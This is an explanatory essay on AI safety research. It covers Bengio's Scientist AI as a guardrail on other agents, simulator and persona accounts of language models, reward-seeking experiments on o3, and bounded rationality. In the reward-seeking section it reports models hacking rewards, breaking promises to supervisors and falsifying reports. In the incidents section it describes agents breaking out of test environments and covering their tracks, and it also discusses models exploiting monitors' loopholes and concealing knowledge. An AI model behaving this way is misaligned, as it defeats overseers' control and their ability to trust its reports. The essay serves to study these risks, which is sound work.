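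The paper suggests looking for such accidents by searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss, and testing whether any information available to the training process helps to identify them. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search might have missed them.

### What the predictor knows and what it says

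Most of the plain facts in the data would come from mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurements. The data on history, politics and what people want would consist almost entirely of records of who said what. The predictor would have to learn the idea of a true statement from the first group of subjects and apply it to the second.

Bengio expects this to work because the Explainer always has to consider whether a claim is true, even where the data never settle it. Facts also tend to explain more than claims do. If a drug works, that one fact accounts for trial results, doctors' advice and patients' reports in several languages. In the interview, Wiblin said he could imagine the approach carrying over well to psychology or failing completely. Bengio answered that if it failed, the predictor would probably be unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. Where evidence is thin,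 the predictor might instead learn to treat "true" as "what a respectable source would say" and confidently repeat respectable opinion. The paper proposes tests that could reveal this, such as asking about the same claim in both forms and checking whether the answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a fact. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, whereas under the paper's approach, a scientific theory that people communicate would be recorded as something they said. The paper sets requirements for the software that sorts the data but does not supply that software. Bengio thinks a small share of errors would make little difference, because the verified facts mainly serve to teach the predictor how to express that something is true.

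Even a predictor with the right idea of truth might not report everything it has learned. Its network may contain information that its answers leave out or contradict, a problem alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio maintained that Scientist AI may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Its explanations consist of ordinary sentences, and training penalises the predictor for assigning them inconsistent probabilities. But the network could hold information in a form that no sentence expresses, and the paper acknowledges that it solves the problem only in part.

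The claim about lying is also limited, because the paper proves only that confident errors become rare with enough training. For example, the predictor would seldom give a statement a probability of more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the kinds of questions people ask. A few questions could still produce confident errors, and someone might deliberately search for those questions.

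### Guarding other companies' agents

This limit matters because LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail on other companies' agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems the guardrail would monitor.

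An agent trained by reinforcement learning might learn which actions the guardrail approves, including harmful ones it approves by mistake. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest between the two is "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together in one network, and keeping the agent from exploiting areas where the guardrail is uncertain. LawZero cannot do this with an agent that another company trains, but it can have the guardrail reject actions when its estimate of harm is unreliable. This helps as long as the guardrail detects when its estimate is unreliable.

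Bengio said a guardrail needs less computing than the agent it watches because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also criticised the small monitors that companies use today, saying that a smarter agent could find their loopholes. A guardrail as capable as the agent would avoid this problem but would roughly double the cost of training. Bengio favours Scientist AI over a second language model because the second model might have hidden goals too. If the training works as intended, Scientist AI would have this advantage even against a somewhat more capable agent.

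In the longer term, Bengio wants to build agents from the predictor itself. A scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then choose among the actions. This would turn a tool into an agent, much as critics of tool AI predicted. Bengio accepts this but argues that the goals would at least be in code people can inspect. He says the same mathematics can provide guarantees for such agents, but the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor.

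The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, harm from honest and uncoordinated mistakes, questions designed to trick the predictor, or interactions among several predictors. Bengio now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power than people are to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he sees a technical path to preventing loss of control. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several, and proposes adding independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

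### Cost, competition and LawZero's plans

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be at least as capable as ordinary models of the same size. It could use the same raw data and network designs, and a model that learns causes rather than surface patterns should cope better when circumstances change. It could also help choose experiments by estimating how much each would reveal, which partly answers Gwern's argument that agents learn faster because they choose what to observe. Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be this capable, since companies would presumably be investing more in the approach if it were. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies under intense competition concentrate on small improvements to what they already do. Both explanations are plausible, but they are not evidence that the design performs well.

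LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further and claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the predictor, since training it to match the posterior serves both aims. The complete system still has a trade-off, because lowering the threshold for harm makes it withhold more of its useful answers.

Wiblin also reports that unnamed critics think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. LawZero has a large budget for a nonprofit, but not for a developer of frontier models. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA, and in September up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

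LawZero therefore plans two cheaper kinds of experiment. One is to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to continue training a large existing model with Scientist AI's data format and objective, to see whether it becomes more honest without losing ability. Changes in ability are hard to measure. Bengio said that most openly available models score worse on standard tests after almost any extra training, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests.

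The second route would produce the more capable system but lose the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. Bengio expects early versions to take shortcuts and probably not meet all the theorem's conditions, so the case for the first guardrails will depend mainly on how they perform in tests.

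## Language models as simulators of agents, and what reinforcement learning adds

Scientist AI would learn to estimate whether a claim is true. Commercial language models start by learning a simpler task, predicting the next piece of a text. Much of that text comes from people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well will often write as if it had goals too. This doesn't show that the model has goals of its own, which may depend on how developers train it afterwards.

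### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In pre-training, the first phase of training, it works through an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. At each position it receives the penalty

−log P(actual next token | text so far),

and the training software adjusts the network to make the penalty smaller. To produce new text, other software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

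Pre-training lacks the incentive that made oracles dangerous, which was to make predictions that help bring about their own outcomes. People wrote the training text before training began, so a prediction cannot change it, and the network does best by matching how often each continuation occurs.

Matching those frequencies takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. The essay also describes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. When a Claude model fresh from pre-training continued the story, David wrote her a lukewarm reference. The network needed some model of David's ambition to write that ending, but, like a novelist, it did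 not need to want the job itself.

### One network, many characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such a network a simulator, to distinguish it from the characters in its output, much as the laws of physics are distinct from the people and objects that obey them. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar case in 2023 and described chatbots as engaged in role play. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start.

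A language model can also simulate agents with different goals from the same prompt. Suppose a prompt reads, "At eleven the engineers told the grid's control system that they would switch it off at midnight." In one run, the model continues with a control system that backs up its settings and prepares the handover. In another, the control system changes the passwords and locks the engineers out. Had the prompt opened like a maintenance log, the handover would have been almost certain, while a thriller-like opening would have made the lockout more likely.

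The network need not share the second character's wish to survive to keep its penalty low. Suppose 70% of such scenes in the training text end in a handover and 30% in a lockout. A network that gives the endings those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A network that made survival more likely, by giving each ending 50%, would average 0.69, and training would push it back towards the 70/30 split. A network could in principle contain a goal that never affected its predictions during training, but next-token prediction would give that goal no advantage.

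The simulator model does not assume that the system has a lasting goal of its own. It still assumes that the system can plan, because a network that imitates good planners well enough will produce good plans.

### Risks that depend on the character

If a scaffold runs the second character's commands on a real grid, real engineers lose access to it, even though the goal belonged to a character.

Simulated characters do pose a less unified danger than a single agent with lasting goals. A character's wish to survive lasts only as long as the text that expresses it, and a reckless grid manager in one conversation gets no help from a cautious one in another. The network that simulates them also has no goal of protecting either from retraining. These limits are weaker in commercial products, because a company that sells an assistant wants the same character to appear in millions of conversations,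 and a fault in that character would appear in all of them.

Safety then depends on which character the model produces and how stable it is. *Simulators vs Agents*, a series of forum posts, warns that a system might behave well only because it happens to be simulating someone who does. Marks and colleagues describe research that found a direction in models' internal activity corresponding to the helpful assistant character. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, shifted the activity away from this direction, and the models then behaved less like an assistant. The text a model has already written can also change the character. Once an answer to a harmful request begins with "Sure, here's", the most likely continuation is what someone who has agreed to help would write.

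A simulated character can try to preserve itself even if the model predicting it has no such drive. Bengio, who prefers to model these systems as goal-seekers, acknowledges that imitation may contribute to this behavior, since self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with part of a sentence about a secret goal it must not reveal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the stock example in writing about AI takeover.

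A model that imitates self-preservation would resist shutdown wherever that suits the character, even if resisting achieves nothing, whereas instrumental convergence implies that a system will resist when doing so helps with its goal. Developers could reduce the imitated kind by changing the model's training data. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of good AI behaviour to the pre-training data led to a better-behaved assistant, while adding descriptions of bad behaviour had the opposite effect.

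### When the likeliest author is a misaligned AI

People might also use a predictor to obtain future knowledge, for example by asking it to continue a document dated 2040 that describes a better power grid. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, warns that misaligned AI systems may write some of the text in 2040, and that an accurate predictor would imitate this text too, including any flaw those systems had planted in the design.

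The danger grows with the quality of the work requested. In an invented example, the model expects people to write 95% of documents in 2040, well-behaved AI systems 4% and misaligned ones 1%. Suppose that one human document in 10,000 contains a design as good as the prompt describes, compared with one AI document in 100. The probability that a misaligned AI wrote this particular document is then

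(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 17%.

Asking for something a good human engineer could write next year would carry much less of this risk but would also be less useful. Hubinger and colleagues also considered prompts that describe a world where a misaligned AI is less likely to exist. These work only if the model makes its predictions as if the description were true, and it might instead assign a high probability to someone having invented the description to steer the prediction.

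The predictor in this example is accurate and has no goal, but it may output a plan that serves a goal. Scientist AI's distinction between what is true and what someone would write is meant to avoid this. Ordinary language models already draw on text about AI, and Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current chatbots play.

### From many characters to one assistant

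After pre-training, developers fine-tune the network on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues propose that this post-training mostly selects and refines one character from those the network can already play. They call this the persona selection model and credit janus, Shanahan and others with the general idea. They predict that rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it.

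The prediction explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it, the model also began expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. People who slip security flaws into other people's code are more often careless or malicious than well-meaning, so the training is evidence about the Assistant's character. When researchers used the same code but changed the users' requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the model did not become broadly misaligned, because complying with such a request is weak evidence about a person's motives. If the model had learned only which code to produce, we would not expect the other opinions it expressed to change in one case but not the other.

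Evidence from inside the networks also supports this view. A study of GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controlled this broad misalignment and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Trained assistants also often revert to prediction outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

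Other results suggest that the network is no longer a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless probability exercise (heads) and a request for help with a mass poisoning (tails). The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant, and it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, whereas the version before post-training usually put both outcomes at about 50%. An ideal predictor would have no reason to expect a user's coin flip to depend on the Assistant's preferences. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the other characters it writes.

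A system can also deceive people without containing a deceptive character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as Alice except when the Olympics come up, and then switch to Bob. Neither character lies, but the system conceals information it has, and testing Alice's honesty would not reveal this. The researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They think a large increase in post-training could create goals that belong to no character.

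### Rewarding outputs for their effects

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training most likely to do this, because it selects outputs for their effects. A command to rewrite the grid's simulator scores well in pre-training if a human author would have written it at that point, but in reinforcement learning it scores well if the tests pass afterwards, even if a human author would be unlikely to write it. Bengio distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning: rewarding chains of reasoning that reach a checkable answer, agents that complete tasks with software tools, and behaviour that human raters approve of.

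Reinforcement learning, which selects outputs for their effects, does not necessarily turn a simulator into a planner. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that this training changes how often Qwen models use problem-solving strategies they already had. This can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others that need the strategies it now uses less, without teaching it anything new.

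The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours spread. With each batch of training, the weight of a behaviour, on a logarithmic scale, grows by

Δθ = k × f × A.

Here f is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how far their average reward exceeds the average for all attempts at the same task, and k is a constant of the training recipe. If the behaviour's average reward is g higher than that of the alternatives, then A = (1 − f) × g, since the behaviour itself raises the overall average. For g = 1, a behaviour found in 1% of attempts gains about 0.01k per batch, while one found in half gains 0.25k. A high-reward trick that the model almost never tries can therefore take a long time to become common.

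The formula connects the two accounts by treating imitation as what determines which behaviours are common at the start, and rewards as what determines which of them become more common. Knowing how common behaviours were before reinforcement learning helped the Beam researchers predict the final model's behaviour, but their predictions were more accurate when they also used the reward advantage, and some frequencies changed dramatically.

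When rewards are flawed, undesirable behaviour can score well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes, such as one in which a model evaluates its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This is reward hacking, which a model can do from habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency in which the model represents the process that scores its outputs (the grader) and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model more closely resembles a rational agent, because the same aim can produce a new tactic whenever the grader changes.

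### Does the model follow its grader?

It is hard to detect reward-seeking from behaviour, because developers try to reward what they want and a model that cares only about the reward will usually do the same things as one that cares about their intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks:

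1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style and a rival authority prefers the opposite. The rival was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without stating the preferences in the prompt.
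4. They compared how often the two copies used the style.

If R is the share of programs written in style s, the measure is

grader gap = R(grader prefers s, rival opposes it) − R(grader opposes s, rival prefers it).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader over the rival. The rival is necessary because a model told only about the grader's preferences may infer that users share them, and follow them for the users' sake. Conveying the preferences through training, rather than in the prompt, makes the model less likely to treat them as a trap.

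The researchers applied the test to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more obedient to everyone.

They then replaced programming style with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

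| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to cheat. It mostly stopped cheating when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, regardless of what OpenAI's leadership wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave similar results.

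The method also passed a check using a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to cheat on coding tasks. That version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. However, even deliberate training of this kind may not make a model pursue reward single-mindedly. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained on many exploitable coding tasks also cheated in a chess test, but sometimes ignored shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers.

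These are some of the best results on what reinforcement learning adds, because the experiment changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. However, they cover mainly coding tasks, and the o3 versions had no safety training, so the 87% does not describe the model that OpenAI released. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 and Olmo 3 training runs differ in many ways, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning produces the effect.

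Some evidence comes from the internal representations of other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between environments that are easy and hard to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. Anthropic's researchers also found that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

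None of this settles why a model follows its grader. It might treat reward as an end in itself, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal from being trained away. The second motive requires reasoning about later training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports occasional unprompted examples of this reasoning, in which GLM-5.3 considered such questions as whether a bad action now would make similar actions more likely later. In these examples, the model appeared to think it was protecting goals that its developers shared. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour. A system might instead care about whatever makes an individual action more likely to be reinforced.

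### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Companies train their models on many kinds of task, partly so that the skills will carry over to new ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety may be one such pressure, as an earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

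The post supports the hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, but a simpler invented example shows the idea. Suppose developers run 1,000 training attempts. If every attempt uses the same task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If they spread the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific trick can be reinforced at most 10 times. Now suppose that half of what a model learns about pleasing the grader on one task carries over to the others. Pleasing the grader can then be reinforced the equivalent of 10 + 0.5 × 990 = 505 times on each task, so it can overtake the task-specific tricks even if it was much rarer at the start.

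The conclusion depends on how well reward-seeking carries over between tasks and whether it improves performance. Readers of the post pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. They also questioned how much thinking about the grader helps when the model still needs the skills for each task. For example, a model that knows its grader rewards working code must still be able to write it. More importantly, doing what the user intended is also a general strategy, so a variety of tasks does not by itself favor reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the user did not want.

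Varied training might also spread traits that developers do want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether good behaviour would carry over to situations outside the training. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. Benchmarks alone cannot settle whether good behaviour carries over, because a capable reward-seeker would also do well on a test of good behaviour if it expected to be graded.

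### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

The goal-seeker and simulator models give different explanations of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. Bengio attributes such behaviour to goals instilled by training. Developers had rewarded the agents for completing tasks, the agents could score better by leaving the test environment, and detection would have stopped them. The simulator model attributes the behaviour to the situation the agents were placed in. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI had loosened some of its models' usual restrictions for the hacking evaluation that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. On the simulator reading, this situation cued the agents to play a skilled hacker, and because skilled hackers in books and on web forums break out of confined systems and cover their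 tracks, the agents needed no goals beyond those of the character.

Both readings fit what happened, so more incidents like it would do little to decide between them. An experiment could separate them by varying the reward and the role independently. Researchers could first keep the hacking scenario but train the model to believe that leaving the test environment earns no reward. A reward-seeker should stay inside, while a model playing a hacker should still try to leave. They could then give the model a bookkeeping task in the role of a scrupulous clerk, and train it to believe that the grader rewards a breakout. A reward-seeker should then try to leave, while a model playing the clerk should not.

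The promise-breaking experiment approximates half of this design, since it kept the scenario fixed and changed what the model believed would be rewarded. The late version of o3 fit the goal-seeker reading much better than the early version did. But a defender of the simulator model can reply that reinforcement learning had selected a new character, something like a student who will do anything for a good mark. To test that reply, researchers would have to vary the character too. If the model kept doing what it believed the grader would reward while writing as a clerk, a hacker or the user, the goal would be hard to attribute to any one character.

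Such a test would be hard to run on advanced models. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused training, its models reasoned about oversight so elaborately in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated. A model that recognised the bookkeeping task as a test might stay inside for that reason alone.

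## Agents with limited computation

An AI system whose goal is a high score from its grader still has to work out, in the time available, which action will earn one. Expected utility theory defines the best action without accounting for the time and computation needed to find it. Models of bounded rationality include these limits, so the agent has the same goal but a limited ability to optimise for it.

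### From good enough to the best program

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people know their options, have stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that anyone does these calculations in complicated situations, and proposed a simpler procedure. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 if both offers came at once, but offers often arrive one at a time, and each must be answered before the next arrives. Simon expected this threshold, or aspiration level, to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce.

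An agent that satisfices, in Herbert Simon's term, accepts the first option that meets a threshold, which saves the effort of searching for the best one. Designers can also impose a threshold to limit how hard a system optimises. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's idea to current AI agents, which cannot compute the best course of action over all possible futures and have to decide when to stop, delegate or ask a human supervisor.

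Satisficing leaves open whether some other way of deciding would do better on the same machine. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that settles this. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Having the program first calculate how long to think doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation takes time too. Russell and Subramanian therefore compared whole programs instead of single actions:

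best program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs l that machine M can run.

V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. Such a program always exists, though it may be hard to find.

In the simplest cases, each method of deciding has a quality q and takes time t. If each second of delay reduces the value of the decision by c, the best method is the one with the highest q − c × t. If there is a known deadline instead, the best is the highest-quality method that finishes in time. When the deadline is uncertain, a less accurate method can be better if it is faster. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A method with quality 0.7 that takes seven seconds has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value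 is 0.21. One with quality 0.5 that takes five seconds has an expected value of 0.25.

The utility function in this theory describes the designers' problem, and the program need not contain it. On a small machine, the best program might be a list of reflexes. Shah's warning about systems that store a utility function and search for ways to increase it would not apply to such a program, even though no other program on that machine would serve the designers' goal better.

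*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same standard to people. In this account, the best mental shortcut maximises the expected utility of the result minus the expected value of the time and attention spent reaching it. People don't have to work out the best shortcut on the spot, because evolution and learning have mostly found it already. The theory explains some well-known biases. For example, focusing on the most extreme outcomes can be an efficient use of limited attention, but it can also make people too afraid of flying and too fond of lotteries.

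Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how closely people meet the standard. In simple visual tasks, people gather more information before deciding than would maximise their reward. When a prediction fails, the method lets researchers revise their assumptions about how much mental effort a task takes. With enough freedom to revise them, researchers could make almost any behaviour look efficient, much as Shah could find a utility function for a robot that only twitches.

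### A shortcut that is nearly always right

Suppose a grid controller receives a warning that a power line is overheating, and every second of delay does $20 of damage. It can immediately shift the load to a neighbouring line, which is the right response to 999 warnings in 1,000. In the remaining case the neighbouring line is also near its limit, and the shift causes an outage that costs $200,000. The controller can instead simulate the whole network, which takes 20 seconds and always gives the right answer.

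The shortcut costs 0.001 × $200,000 = $200 per warning on average, and the simulation costs 20 seconds × $20 per second = $400. Checking the neighbouring line first would be worthwhile if it took less than ten seconds, but suppose its sensors take 12 seconds. The best program then always uses the shortcut and causes an outage about once in 1,000 warnings, and a controller that never caused this outage would serve the same goal less well.

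The errors are systematic because the shortcut fails whenever the neighbouring line is near its limit. This is most likely on hot afternoons, when many other lines are also near theirs. If a hundred lines each have this controller, many could fail together and cause a blackout far more expensive than the same number of separate outages. The $200 average leaves this out, so the program is the best one only for the environment its designers described.

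The errors also depend on the hardware. A computer ten times as fast would finish the simulation in two seconds, at a cost of $40, so the best program would simulate every time. The outages would stop, even though the controller's purpose would be the same.

Developers can also choose shortcuts for ethical decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems settle conflicts between people by approximating the agreement those people would reach under ideal bargaining conditions, trading effort against accuracy. Such a system could treat someone unfairly despite having sound principles if it used a quick rule in a case that needed more thought.

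### When more thinking changes the plan

Faster hardware made the controller safer, but it could make the coding agent from the earlier grid example more dangerous. Suppose the agent has ten moves at each step and enough computing power to evaluate 1,000 plans, which covers every plan of three steps. If loosening the thresholds and doctoring the simulator takes six steps, the agent would need to evaluate a million plans. Until it can, it does honest maintenance, and its engineers may conclude that it shares their goals. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, evaluating a million plans in five years will cost no more than evaluating 1,000 does today. Tests with a small computing budget are therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will behave with a large one.

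Current language models also give different answers when they reason for longer. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) measured how far models' answers fall short of the best ones under a given utility function. On one set of conversation prompts, a small Llama model scored 0.492, the larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.590, and a much larger model, used as a stand-in for the rational ideal, scored 0.713. Across the experiments, longer chains of reasoning brought models closer to the ideal, with diminishing returns. Longer reasoning doesn't change the network, so the model's goals, if it has any, presumably stay the same.

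Qian and He compare each model with the best possible settings of its parameters and call the shortfall irrationality. This term is too broad, because a model that has never learned some fact counts as irrational for not knowing it. On mathematics problems, their measure is the share of wrong answers. The results show that ability and thinking time affect how well a model serves a given aim, but they don't distinguish an agent that reasons badly from one that lacks the knowledge.

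### Reading goals from imperfect choices

An observer who saw the grid controller cause an outage might wrongly conclude that it gives too little weight to outages. Watching it longer would not correct that conclusion, because the controller repeats the same error whenever the same conditions return, whereas random errors would average out. To tell a bad goal from a shortage of computation, the observer could give the controller more time to compute and see whether its choice changes.

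Predicting an agent's behaviour is difficult even when its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who tries to predict which decisions an agent will avoid in a new situation. The observer has seen the agent's past decisions and the resulting utility, but not its model of the world. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its patients then start taking another drug that changes their blood pressure. Several models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen but differ on which treatment is now better. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, one treatment could be better by as much as 0.4, or the other by as much as 0.8. The observer therefore cannot rule out either choice, even if the AI chooses perfectly by its own model.

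The observer can rule out a decision by a perfect agent only by proving that some alternative is better under every model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues also consider a bounded agent that reliably tells two options apart only if their expected utilities differ by more than a margin λ. For this agent, the observer has to prove an advantage larger than λ. If λ is 0.1 and the observer can prove an advantage of only 0.05, a perfect agent would avoid the worse option, but the bounded one might choose it.

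These results assume that the observer can measure the agent's utility. If the agent has learned a hidden proxy objective, the observer can't rule anything out from past behaviour without assuming something about how closely the proxy follows the measured goal.

A margin can also look like the preferential gaps that Thornley described. An agent with complete preferences might treat the egg and the album alike, with or without the extra dollar, only because it could not detect a difference of one dollar. More time to compare the options should help that agent decide, but it would not help an agent with a real preferential gap.

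The margin also makes an agent exploitable. Suppose three options are worth 0.66, 0.58 and 0.50, and λ is again 0.1. The agent cannot tell the best option from the middle one, or the middle one from the worst. A trader could move it from the best to the worst through two swaps that each look even to the agent, although it would have refused a direct swap. The agent could protect itself by comparing every offer with the option it started with. An agent with an ordinary utility function can therefore follow a dominated strategy because it measures its own utility coarsely.

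### Agents that can change themselves

Small errors can matter much more if an agent can alter its own decision-making, for example by editing its code, influencing its operators or shaping the AI systems that replace it. The usual argument from instrumental convergence is that a rational agent would protect its goal from such changes, because a successor with a different goal would not pursue the present one.

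Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested this argument mathematically. They imagine an agent that receives rewards for playing chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The change looks perfect if the agent judges the future by the new function, but bad if it judges by its current one, because afterwards it would have no reason to win at chess. They proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" means that the agent does as well by its original goal, whether or not people like that goal.

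Their proof assumes that the agent always takes the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption and examines four kinds of imperfection. In its model, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is the discount factor. The maximum total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The following figures come from substituting small error values into the paper's formulas.

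| Imperfection | Size of the error | Upper limit on the loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function slightly wrong | up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 at any time |
| Inaccurate beliefs about the environment | probabilities off by up to 0.01 | 1.7 at any time |
| Too little concern for the future | γ of 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 4.4 at any time |
| Imperfect choice of actions | accepts actions worth up to 0.01 less than the best | 0.01 at step 1, 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, all 10 by step 67 |

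An agent with a slightly wrong utility function loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value compared with the best plan, where ε is the largest error in one step and γ is the discount factor. Over the whole future, those errors can add up to ε/(1 − γ) for any plan. The factor of two comes from the worst case, in which the agent overrates a bad plan and underrates a good one, each by that amount.

This loss does not grow, because an agent that chooses perfectly never accepts a change that looks worse by its own beliefs and values, so if these start nearly right, they stay that way. A constant loss can still be large. With γ = 0.99 and the same error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs, the limit rises to 99.5 out of a possible 100.

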